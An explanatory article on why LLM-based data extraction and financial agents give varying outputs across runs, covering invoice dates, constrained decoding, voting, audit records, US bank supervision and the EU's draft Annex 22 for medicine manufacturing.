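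Replacing the model changes far more values than rerunning it. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two sizes of GPT-5.4 choose the main reason for each of 1,500 hospital admissions from a list of 47. With the same prompt and a temperature of zero, the two models chose different reasons for 46 to 48 percent of admissions. Rewording the prompt changed the larger model's choice for about 12 percent. Murin did not rerun any prompt unchanged, so a small part of these differences may come from non-determinism on the server.

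Murin also found that the list of permitted answers can create disagreement. For 17 other facts about each patient, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". In 68.6 percent of the cases where two versions of the prompt led to different answers, one answer was "no" and the other "not documented". Merging these two options would remove most of the disagreement, but it would then be impossible to tell whether the doctor had ruled something out or had not mentioned it.

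### A million invoices, run twice

Suppose the accounts department asks a model to return the invoice's fields as JSON, a text format that labels each value so that another program can read it. Two runs might give:

```
Run 1:  {"number": "20417", "date": "2026-04-03",
         "due": "2026-05-03", "total": 1180.00}

Run 2:  {"number": "20417", "date": "2026-03-04",
         "due": "2026-05-03", "total": 1180.00}
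```

Only the invoice date, printed as 03/04/2026, has two readings, 3 April and 4 March, so the other three fields should be stable. A good model may still clearly favour April here, because the due date puts the day before the month and the total is in euros. The two readings are more likely to be almost equally probable on an invoice that has no address and writes every date in digits.

Suppose the department reruns the extraction on a million invoices, perhaps to add a field. If 0.1 percent of the dates change, 1,000 records will differ even though the invoices are the same. If each record has ten fields and each field changes independently at that rate, about 10,000 records will differ. The 0.1 percent rate is a modest assumption. At the 1.67 percent that Versteeg and colleagues measured for changes in meaning, 16,700 of a million values would change.

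Even if the average accuracy stays the same, the department has to explain the changes. If a clerk corrected 50 invoices in the same week, a comparison of the old and new tables will show 1,050 differences, and nothing in the tables will distinguish the clerk's corrections from the other 1,000.

A regression test that compares the model's output for 300 stored invoices with the correct dates can hide non-determinism or fail because of it. Suppose 2,000 of the million invoices are toss-ups between the correct date and a wrong one, and the results for the rest never change, so that two runs disagree on about 1,000. A random set of 300 has a 55 percent chance of containing no toss-ups. The test will then pass every time, and the developer may conclude that the model is deterministic. If the set contains at least one, the test will fail in at least half of all runs, even if nobody has changed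 the software. The developer could remove the unstable invoices from the set, but errors from a slightly worse model would show up first on those invoices.

Accounts software often recognises a repeated invoice by its supplier, number, date and amount. If the supplier resends invoice 20417 as a reminder and the model reads the date as 4 March this time, the two records won't match, and the company may pay 1,180 euros twice. The software could ignore the date, but then it might reject a genuine invoice from a supplier that restarts its numbering every year.

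A join links the rows of two tables that share a value. To convert the invoice into dollars, for instance, the software looks up the exchange rate for the invoice date. The lookup succeeds whether the model extracts 4 March or 3 April, because both dates have a rate. The wrong date changes the amount in the accounts without an error message and moves the expense into a month that the department may already have closed. In other cases, the join finds no match. Chen and colleagues' models sometimes wrote "HP" and sometimes "hypersensitivity pneumonitis" for the same disease. A report that looks up patients by the full name would omit those labelled "HP" unless someone had standardised the labels first.

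A company can avoid many of these problems by storing and reusing the first answer, as long as it does not need to process the documents again.

### Constrained decoding gives a valid date, not the same date

A model may also return text that the next program cannot read, such as a date with a comment attached. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the required format. Suppose the format is a four-digit year, a hyphen, a two-digit month, a hyphen and a two-digit day. For each token, the software takes these steps:

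1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format.
3. It gives all the other tokens a probability of zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, by sampling or greedy decoding, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Where the format leaves only one option, such as a hyphen, the software can write it without running the model. Here is how the process might go for the invoice date, if each token is one character:

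```
Text so far     Allowed next     Top allowed logits         Picked
2026            -                (no need to compute)       -
2026-           0 or 1           0: 21       1: 9           0
2026-0          1 to 9           4: 14.0625  3: 14          4
```

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing "April" or "Issue date:" at any of these points. But 3 and 4 are both valid in the last row, and a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The next run may produce 2026-03-04, which is just as valid as 2026-04-03. Constrained decoding reduces variation in the raw text to about the level of variation in the extracted value, but the value can still change between runs.

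Enforcing an output format can add instability if the format doesn't allow the right answer. If an invoice has no date but the format requires one, the software blocks "not found" and the model has to write some date. The remaining tokens may have similar probabilities, so small disturbances can easily change the result. A format that permits an empty value avoids this.

Morgado and colleagues found that constrained decoding can also lower accuracy. With the simplest prompt, it reduced the precision of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS from 0.871 to 0.657 and its recall from 0.884 to 0.803. Without constrained decoding, another model, MedLlama, failed to produce the right format for any of the 1,342 reports. Adding the constraint made all its replies valid, but with the simplest prompt the model found almost none of the measurements. Its accuracy was 86.4 percent, the same score a program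 would get by leaving every field empty, because most fields had no measurement to find.

These losses are not inevitable. Fink and colleagues also imposed a fixed format, and their best models reached an F1 score of 0.98. The two teams used different software, models and documents, so a company would need to test its own combination.

Another option is to let the model write freely and repair the format afterwards. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, did this for 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. They gave each paper to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 with a list of 21 fields to fill in, and processed each reply in up to three stages:

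1. A program tried to read the reply as JSON.
2. If that failed, simple rules fixed missing or mismatched brackets, quotation marks and surplus commas.
3. If the reply was still unreadable, the smaller model GPT-4.1-mini received it with an instruction to correct only the format.

For example, the second stage could turn the first of these lines into the second:

```
{"country": "Italy", "code_available": "yes",
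{"country": "Italy", "code_available": "yes"}
```

All 536 papers ended up with readable output, and Cinar and colleagues state that no stage changed an extracted value. The first two stages are deterministic code. The third relies on a model to follow its instruction, so a cautious user would compare the values before and after the repair.

Readable output was not always correct. GPT-4.1 scored 78 percent and GPT-5.0 scored 82 percent when their output was checked against a table that human reviewers had taken about a year to compile. GPT-5.0's scores for single fields ranged from 37 percent for the authors' specialisms to 100 percent for whether the paper stated its purpose, for which the right answer was always "yes". Compiling the table also involved judgment, since pairs of reviewers had agreed on only 74 percent of entries before a third person settled their disputes.

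Cinar and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1 and did not repeat any run, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They expected the fixed answer options to limit the variation substantially. Fixed options prevent rewording, but a model that gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities can still return either.

### Voting over several runs

A company can run the model on each document several times and keep the most common value. How much this helps depends on how often the model returns that value. Suppose it returns April in 90 percent of runs and March in the rest. Two single runs then have an 18 percent chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

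With five runs, April wins the vote if it appears at least three times:

$$10 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 0.9^5 \approx 0.991$$

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways in which three or four of the five runs can be the ones that return April. If the company repeats the whole vote another day, the two results disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.991 × 0.009, or about 1.7 percent. The same calculation for weaker preferences gives:

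| Share of runs with the favoured value | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of 5 disagree | Two votes of 25 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% | less than 0.001% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 26% |

Voting works well for values that were already fairly stable and poorly for near-ties, which cause most of the problems. If the model returns its most common value 60 percent of the time, each vote would need about 100 runs to bring the disagreement between repeated votes down to 4 percent. For a million invoices, even five runs each means paying for five million requests. Voting also selects the value the model returns most often, which may be wrong.

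The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. At a temperature of zero, they may not be, because the computations for five copies of a request sent together may all be rounded the same way. All five would then agree, but they could agree on a different answer the next day.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) used a model to extract rules from 90 paragraphs of a lending policy, ran it five times, and combined the results by voting. Each run found between 34 and 36 rules, and together the runs found 37 different ones. Of these, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. The researchers kept the 36 rules that at least three runs had found. The vote didn't determine how to word the rules, so for each one they used the version from a randomly chosen run.

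Repeated runs can also show which records a person should check. Versteeg and colleagues suggest combining several runs with a consistency check and having a researcher review the conflicts. For the invoice date, this would cost less than running the model 100 times and would use information the model may not have, such as the clerk's knowledge of the supplier. However, two runs would catch only about half of the near-ties, because in the other half both runs would happen to give the same answer.

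### Checking a value against its source

A regex copies each value from a known position in the document, so it is what Kassaie and Tompa call a strict extractor. A language model instead writes a new string, which may closely resemble the source without being identical.

Bendová and colleagues compared 100 passages that the model had supposedly copied from verdicts with the originals, and only 26 matched exactly. Another 71 were between 95 and 99 percent the same, and the worst fell between 80 and 89 percent. They then used a program to replace each passage with the most similar stretch of the verdict, so every passage in their final table is a true quotation. This also removes small variations between runs if the program finds the same stretch each time.

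For short values, a program can search the document for what the model returned. Morgado and colleagues did this with a regex and discarded any measurement that did not appear in the report. The check helped most where the model had invented values. For GPT-OSS with constrained decoding and the simplest prompt, it raised precision from 0.657 to 0.858. But recall fell from 0.803 to 0.739 because the check also discarded some correct values, such as 0.93 when the doctor had typed ",93". Without constrained decoding, few of the returned values were missing from the text, and for some models the check slightly lowered precision.

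The date on the invoice raises a similar problem. The model returns 2026-04-03, but the invoice contains only "03/04/2026", so a search for the returned value would fail even when the date is right. The department could instead ask the model to quote the date as printed and leave the conversion to a rule:

```
Model quotes:     03/04/2026
Search finds it:  characters 33 to 42
Supplier's rule:  day first
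Stored date:      2026-04-03
```

This also removes the near-tie between March and April. The model now only has to copy ten characters, which it should do consistently. The supplier's date format then determines the month, as it did in the regex pipeline. The department loses some of the model's flexibility, because someone has to record a format for each supplier that writes dates in digits.

GPT-4o followed a similar instruction well on the veterinary records. At a temperature of zero, its quotations were exact slightly more often than those of human readers, though at higher temperatures they were exact less often. An exact quotation can still be the wrong one. If the model quotes "3 May 2026" as the invoice date, the search will find that text on the invoice even though it is the due date. The regex avoids that mistake by requiring the words "Invoice date:" before the match. A program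 could apply the same test to the model's quotation, but it would then reject the new supplier's invoice, where the date follows the word "Issued".

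## IBM's test of whether outputs can be reproduced for a bank audit

A bank may have to justify a decision years after making it. If a rule-based program made the decision, the bank can rerun the program on the same data and show an auditor the same result. In *LLM Output Drift*, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested whether language models' outputs can be reproduced in the same way. They concluded that small models suit regulated work and large ones do not. Their measurements show that some set-ups reproduce outputs far more consistently than others, but don't establish that model size is the reason.

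### Five models and three tasks

The three tasks resemble office work at a bank. In the first, models answered questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, which were each between 1.4 and 1.7 million characters long. A search program added relevant passages to the prompt, and the model had to cite the filing it used. In the second, models wrote a client summary as JSON, including a legal disclaimer that had to match a template exactly. In the third, they translated plain English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and ran the queries on an invented database with about 1,000 entries.

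Five models each did three tasks 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. Khatchadourian and Franco counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched.

They also tried to keep the input and settings fixed. A search program may return two equally relevant passages in either order, which changes the prompt, so theirs always sorted ties by the section of the filing and then by passage number. Every request used a fixed seed. For each run, they logged the prompt, the reply, the passages used, the settings, and the versions of the model and software.

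Another check for changes of substance compared the citations and figures in the replies. A third compared database totals with the known totals and allowed a difference of 5 percent, a margin taken from auditors, who use it to judge whether an error matters to a company's accounts. That margin is too loose for a single payment, because a total of 1,230 euros would pass on the invoice for 1,180.

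The table shows the share of identical outputs at each temperature:

| Model | Filings, 0 | Filings, 0.2 | Queries, 0 | Queries, 0.2 | Summaries, 0 | Summaries, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
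| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At temperature zero, the two smallest models repeated every output, while GPT-OSS-120B repeated two in 16. For most models, answers to the questions about filings varied the most, as might be expected of prose.

At a temperature of 0.2, only 56 percent of Qwen's answers about filings were identical, even with a fixed seed and a server that handled one request at a time. Sampling should be repeatable under those conditions, so the seed may not have worked as intended.

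### Was size the reason?

Khatchadourian and Franco sort the models into three tiers. They recommend models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks, limit those with 40 to 70 billion to structured tasks such as database queries, and label the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". They describe non-determinism at the largest scale as "an emergent property of model architecture".

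The gap between 16 out of 16 and 2 out of 16 is too wide to be due to chance, but the models differed in more than size. Qwen ran on Ollama, a program for running models on a local computer, and the other four ran on watsonx.ai, IBM's cloud service. A large model may need several GPUs, a cloud server may batch requests from different customers, and GPT-OSS-120B is both a reasoning model and a mixture-of-experts model. Any of these could cause more token flips.

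The paper's results are also evidence against model size as the explanation for inconsistent outputs. Llama-3.3-70B is nearly nine times as large as Granite-3-8B, but on the same service it was just as consistent on two of the three tasks. The Feynman experiment provides stronger evidence, because a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B became fully repeatable on a batch-invariant server.

The claim that determinism carries over from one provider to another is also weakly supported, because no model ran on both services. Qwen was consistent on one and Granite on the other, which does not show that either would give the same text on both. A better test would run one model on two services, and several sizes of one model family on the same server.

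Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured "repeatability, not correctness". A bank that relied on their tiers could therefore avoid an accurate model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which did well in Chen and colleagues' test on clinic notes. Khatchadourian and Franco also apply their findings to credit decisions, but none of their three tasks involved one.

### How many matching runs are enough?

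Sixteen identical outputs do not guarantee that the seventeenth will match. Khatchadourian and Franco give a 95 percent confidence interval for each result, using a formula called the Wilson interval. When all *n* runs match, its lower limit is

$$\frac{n}{n + 3.84} = \frac{16}{19.84} \approx 80.6\%$$

A perfect score in 16 runs is therefore compatible with a system that deviates in almost one run out of five.

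A simpler calculation, the rule of three, shows how many runs a bank would need. Suppose each run has a probability *p* of a mismatch, independent of the other runs. The chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

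$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a mismatch | Upper limit from 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| 48 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a mismatch rate of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 runs with no mismatches. If one of the 300 runs differs, the upper limit on the mismatch rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

Qwen may have produced identical outputs in more than 16 runs per task. The paper lists separate results for 1, 4 and 16 simultaneous requests, all with identical outputs at temperature zero. If each level had its own 16 runs, Qwen had 48 matching runs per task. But the stated total of 480 runs allows only 16 per task at each temperature.

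Three hundred runs of one prompt reveal little about other prompts, because near-ties occur in some documents and not in others. A bank would learn more by choosing 300 documents at random and processing each one twice, under different loads. If all 300 pairs matched, the bank could be 95 percent confident that a rerun would change the output for fewer than about 1 percent of its documents, which could still mean about 10,000 changes in a million invoices.

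### The same decision by a different route

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) continued this work with agents, which are models that call other programs, such as databases, while they work on a task. The tests used 50 invented transaction alerts and 50 invented problems in financial data. The agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate each alert. For each data problem, it had to apply a fix, escalate, or quarantine the record.

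Qwen2.5-7B, which had a perfect score in 2025 on a different set of tasks, ran eight times on each case at temperature zero with a fixed seed. It made the same decision all eight times on every alert, but on only 47 of the 50 data problems.

Repeated runs of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model that did badly in 2025, were unanimous on 86 percent of alerts and 84 percent of data problems. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both models ran on Ollama with the same settings. It suggests that something about the GPT-OSS models makes them less repeatable, though the cause could just as easily be their reasoning or their mixture-of-experts design as their size. Khatchadourian no longer sorts models into tiers by size and says the data cannot separate the effects of model family, prompt, software and provider settings.

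The study also tested hosted models, but ran each case only three times, which makes their results look more consistent. If an agent makes its usual decision 90 percent of the time and one other decision the rest of the time, three runs will all agree on 73 percent of cases, but eight runs will all agree on only 43 percent.

In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran newer models three times on each of 100 similar cases. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, compared the agents' decisions and also the steps they took to reach them. These are the average shares of runs that matched the most common result for a case:

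| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of the calls | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33 percent, so the full sequences of steps repeated fairly rarely. Some differences were harmless, such as a reworded reason for escalating a case. Others changed the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a missing security code. Its search term in one run found nothing, but the term it used in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases that staff had escalated. The model escalated the case all three times, so an auditor who saw only the decisions would not know that one of them was made without that precedent.

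### Running a request again or showing what happened

An auditor can check a past output in two ways. In re-execution, the bank runs the old request again and compares the new output with the old one. In reconstruction, the bank uses stored records to show what the request contained and what the model returned.

Saved records can let readers reconstruct a result even when they can't rerun the model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 published claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, using a language model for an extraction step. Singh did not record the system or its settings, so nobody can repeat that step exactly. Readers can still check it because Singh released the raw output of each pass and a hash of each source, a short code that changes if the file changes. Singh calls the extraction "auditable but not re-executable". Likewise,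 the records released with *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) let readers redo the statistics on 1,800 runs, but not reproduce the original calls to the provider.

The two methods need different records:

| What the bank keeps | For reconstruction | For re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| The full input, including hidden instructions and retrieved passages | Needed | Needed |
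| The raw output, including errors and retries | Needed | Needed for comparison |
| The value the software took from the output, and the code that extracted it | Needed | Needed |
| Replies from databases and other tools | Needed | Needed, in a form the agent can query again |
| The model | Name and version | The weights, or a provider that still serves them |
| Temperature and seed, as the software sent them | Useful | Needed |
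| Server software, type of GPU and number of GPUs | Useful | Needed in working order |
| Who approved the result, and when | Needed | Not needed |

An agent's run is especially hard to repeat. If the agent looks up a customer's balance again, the balance may have changed. The bank can store the old reply and return it during the rerun, but the agent may send a different request, for which no stored reply exists. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in advance how the test should handle such requests. If the agent can change data, the bank also has to reset the data before each rerun.

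Reconstruction depends on accurate logs, and Khatchadourian found several faults in his own. The logs for *Replayable Financial Agents* gave the temperature of the Claude runs as zero, but the software had never sent that setting. When the software could not find a decision in a reply, it entered "investigate" or "quarantine" by default. The log did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions, so an auditor could mistake a software failure for the model's judgment.

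The code that reads the output can matter as much as the model. Singh changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same text. A bank that stored the model's text but not the code that read it might be unable to explain the resulting value in its accounts.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from each of the records of 48 agent runs. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because every record now lacked the same information, and the records still passed a format check. A second log, kept by the program that carried out the calls, revealed the omission in all 48 runs. A bank therefore has good reason to log an agent's actions in two places.

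Hashes can help show that nobody has altered a log, but a bank could replace both the log and its hashes. *Measurement Boundaries* acknowledges this weakness in its own files, whose hashes have no timestamp from an outside party. A bank could address the weakness by having an outside party timestamp each hash when the bank makes the record.

An auditor can independently check the records by running the system again. If a deterministic system returns exactly the logged output, the log is probably genuine. If a non-deterministic system returns something else, the log may be false or the output may have varied. Determinism also helps the auditor test what drove a decision, for example by changing only an applicant's income and seeing whether the decision changes. With a non-deterministic model, the auditor has to run both versions many times to separate the effect of income from ordinary variation.

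The records can be saved as part of testing. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for analysing company finances whose test procedure included archiving its prompts, settings, model versions and retrieval records. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) suggests a regular exercise to check whether such records are usable. A team picks one recent case that involved AI and tries, within a time limit, to assemble a file of timestamped records and approvals that an outsider can follow from start to finish.

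### What US bank supervisors ask for

Khatchadourian and Franco connect their controls to SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

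The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and governance, but it excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also excludes deterministic rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank replaces its invoice regexes with a language model, the guidance covers neither system.

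The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to their use of language models. In April the agencies also announced plans to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation and internal audit, and it bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

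The OCC treats variation as something for banks to manage. A bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its model-risk work to a system's non-determinism and set monitoring thresholds based on the variation it expects, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It may also monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm, which an average would hide.

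Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires identical outputs, because neither sets enforceable requirements. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. Banks do not have to use the framework to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). By contrast, a draft European rule for medicine makers directly addresses non-deterministic models.

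State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The international and market regulators whom Khatchadourian and Franco quote also do not require identical text. The Financial Stability Board asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making", the Bank for International Settlements for clear accountability, and the US derivatives regulator for proper documentation. A bank could meet the last two with good records. Consistency is harder to achieve because two identical applicants should get the same decision, but the letters explaining it could still be worded differently.

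### Drafting suspicious-activity reports

Banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities and describe in writing what happened. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism*, published in November 2026, presents a design in which AI agents draft these reports. The design allows the wording to vary and relies on checks of the content.

The agents take their facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores people, accounts and transactions and the links between them. Two layers of automated judges then assess the drafts. A person also reviews them. Before a new version of the system goes into use, it has to pass regression tests on a golden dataset, a set of stored cases with approved results.

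Suppose a customer makes nine cash deposits of 9,000 dollars each. Two runs might give:

```
Draft 1:  Between 2 and 13 March, the customer made nine
          cash deposits totalling $81,000.
Draft 2:  The customer deposited $81,000 in cash from
          2 to 13 March, in nine separate transactions.
```

A test that compares the two drafts as strings would fail, even though both are correct. A program that checks the number of deposits, the total and the dates against the bank's records would pass both. It would also pass a draft that omitted the transfer of the whole sum abroad the next day, unless it also checked that the draft mentioned that transfer.

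Models used as judges can vary too, and adding a model does not always help. *DFAH-Bench* found that agents in a simulated banking test completed more tasks with simple structural checks alone than with either of two set-ups that added a model to approve their actions. Khatchadourian limits this finding to the systems tested, partly because 47 of the 1,080 outcomes were missing. Approving an agent's actions also differs from judging a draft, but the result is a reason to use ordinary code wherever it can check a fact.

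Release tests also cover only the changes the bank knows about. The server faults at Anthropic in 2025 would not have triggered a release test, since customers had installed nothing new. A bank that uses a hosted model would also need to run the same tests on a schedule.

Once an analyst approves a draft and the bank files it, that text is the official report, and nobody needs the model to produce it again. An auditor can compare the report with the transactions and see who signed it. The analyst still has to read every draft for omissions. This is reasonable for reports that someone would otherwise have written by hand, but checking a million invoices this way would cancel much of the saving.

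## The European draft rule against non-deterministic AI in medicine manufacturing

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft rule for medicine factories that would let an AI model take part in critical decisions only if it always gives the same output for the same input. The draft also explicitly bars language models from those decisions. Called Annex 22, it would join the annexes to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine is safe and of the right quality. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the rule with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from outside the EU.

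The older Annex 11 covers computer systems in general. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, regulators last revised it substantially in 2011 and did not write it with machine learning in mind.

### What counts as critical

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models trained on data, not to software that follows explicit rules. Models used in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, must be static and deterministic. A static model does not keep learning during use, and the draft defines a deterministic model as one that provides identical outputs "when given identical inputs". On that basis, the draft states that it does not apply to generative AI and large language models, and that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications.

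Suppose a factory receives an ingredient with this certificate:

```
Batch: 7731
Purity: 99.2 %
Retest date: 03/04/2027
```

The factory may not use the ingredient after its retest date without testing it again. A regex can copy the date into the stock system, using a rule that specifies the supplier's date format. Annex 11 covers that software. If a language model replaces the regex and reads 4 March as 3 April, the factory could use the ingredient for 30 days too long. That would affect both product quality and data integrity, so the draft would prohibit using the model for this task, however rarely it made the mistake.

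The draft allows language models in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose. It does not list critical and non-critical applications or settle whether a person's approval can make a critical application non-critical. A manufacturer whose staff confirm every retest date might argue that the model no longer affects the product directly. An inspector could reply that a wrong date still reaches the stock system if staff miss it.

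For the models it covers, the draft lets a manufacturer do less testing if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then document that person's responsibilities, monitor how consistently they perform, and keep records of their reviews. In some cases, the person may have to check every output.

### A repeatable language model would still be barred

The words "following the above" present the ban on language models as a consequence of the conditions before it, and the draft gives no other reason. But whether output varies depends on the server as well as the model. An open-weight model with fixed weights on a batch-invariant server would be both static and deterministic under the draft's definition. Even sampling at a temperature of 1 could count as deterministic if the seed is part of the input. The draft would still bar the model because it is a language model. A manufacturer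 could argue that the ban should not apply when the reason for it is absent, but the wording makes no such exception.

Read strictly, the definition could also exclude models that the regulators meant to allow. An image classifier that detects cracks in glass vials may run on a GPU and use the same kinds of matrix multiplication as a language model, so the batch size (the number of images processed together) can change the last digits of its scores. If the system rejects vials with a score of 0.5 or more, it might accept a vial that scores 0.4999 in one batch and reject the same vial at 0.5001 in another. The manufacturer could prevent this by always using the same batch size. The draft does not specify whether "output" means the score or only the decision to accept or reject, which will vary less often.

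Identical inputs are rare on a production line. Two photographs of the same vial differ slightly in light and position, so even a deterministic classifier may accept one and reject the other. But a certificate stored as a text file can stay exactly the same each time the software processes it. The requirement of identical outputs therefore affects document processing more than visual inspection in practice, even though the draft's examples mostly concern sorting products.

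### Requirements that identical output would not meet

A deterministic server would not solve every problem. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) identifies four other parts of the draft that are hard to apply to language models.

The draft rule requires test data to be independent. The manufacturer has to ensure that nobody used the data to develop or train the model, and has to record who has had access to it. Drapeau argues that independence is impossible to prove for a model trained on a huge collection of web text that the manufacturer cannot inspect. If the test cases were in that collection, the model might score well only because it has memorized them.

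However, the draft lets manufacturers avoid much of this problem by collecting test data after training ends. Certificates that suppliers issue after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but very similar ones may have been, so the test could still overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar layouts. The manufacturer would also need fresh certificates for each new version of the model, especially if it had sent the old ones to the provider.

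The draft also requires manufacturers to record which features of the test data led to a decision, and to have someone review whether those features are relevant. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case that shows why. A manufacturer used an AI tool to classify the risk of incidents reported at its factories. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports did not contain those words, it rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high.

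SHAP, one of the methods the draft mentions, estimates how much each feature contributed to a score. Suppose a tool gives an incident report these risk scores, depending on which of two words the report contains:

```
Neither word:      10
"sterile" only:    40
"leak" only:       30
Both words:        80
```

Adding "sterile" raises the score by 30 when "leak" is absent and by 50 when "leak" is present, so its contribution is the average, 40. Adding "leak" raises the score by 20 without "sterile" and by 40 with it, so its contribution is 30. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 10 to 80. A reviewer who saw that "sterile" contributed the most might ask what would happen at a site that never uses the word.

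A report of 300 words has far too many combinations to try them all, so the software has to estimate the contributions from a sample, which still takes many runs of the model. If the model's output also varies from run to run, some of the apparent contributions will be noise. A deterministic server removes that noise, but the software still needs many runs. Asking a language model to explain its answer takes less computation, but as Drapeau points out, the explanation is more output and may not describe how the model reached the answer.

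Under the draft, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable, and manufacturers should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. Drapeau objects that a language model can give a high probability to a false statement. This is a serious problem for free text, but when the model chooses from a short list, the manufacturer can check the scores against known answers. If about 95 percent of the answers with a probability near 95 percent are right, the scores are usable for that task. This check requires access to the probabilities, which hosted reasoning models often do not provide.

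The draft's change control rules require the manufacturer to assess every change to the model or the system around it, and to detect unauthorised changes. The version of a hosted model can change without the customer's knowledge, and Drapeau calls a trigger nobody can observe "a hope" rather than a control. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model itself can control its version and check that the files have not changed. It would still struggle to meet another clause, which requires it to obtain and review documentation of how the supplier trained and tested the model, because developers of large models seldom publish this in full.

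These are better reasons for caution than varying output, since a different server would not remove them. They also make it less necessary to ban language models by name, because a model that failed these requirements could not go into critical use anyway. But a ban is easy to enforce, because an inspector can apply it without judging whether a manufacturer's evidence about a very complex model is good enough.

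### Doing at least as well as the process it replaces

Clause 4.3 requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate.

Suppose a manufacturer finds that its staff misclassify 4 percent of incidents. It then tests a model on 150 incidents, and the model gets three wrong, or 2 percent. That is half the staff's error rate, but with so few cases the model's true rate could be as high as 5.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With six errors in 300 cases, the upper limit falls to 3.9 percent, just below the staff's rate. The staff's 4 percent is also an estimate, so a convincing comparison would need even more cases.

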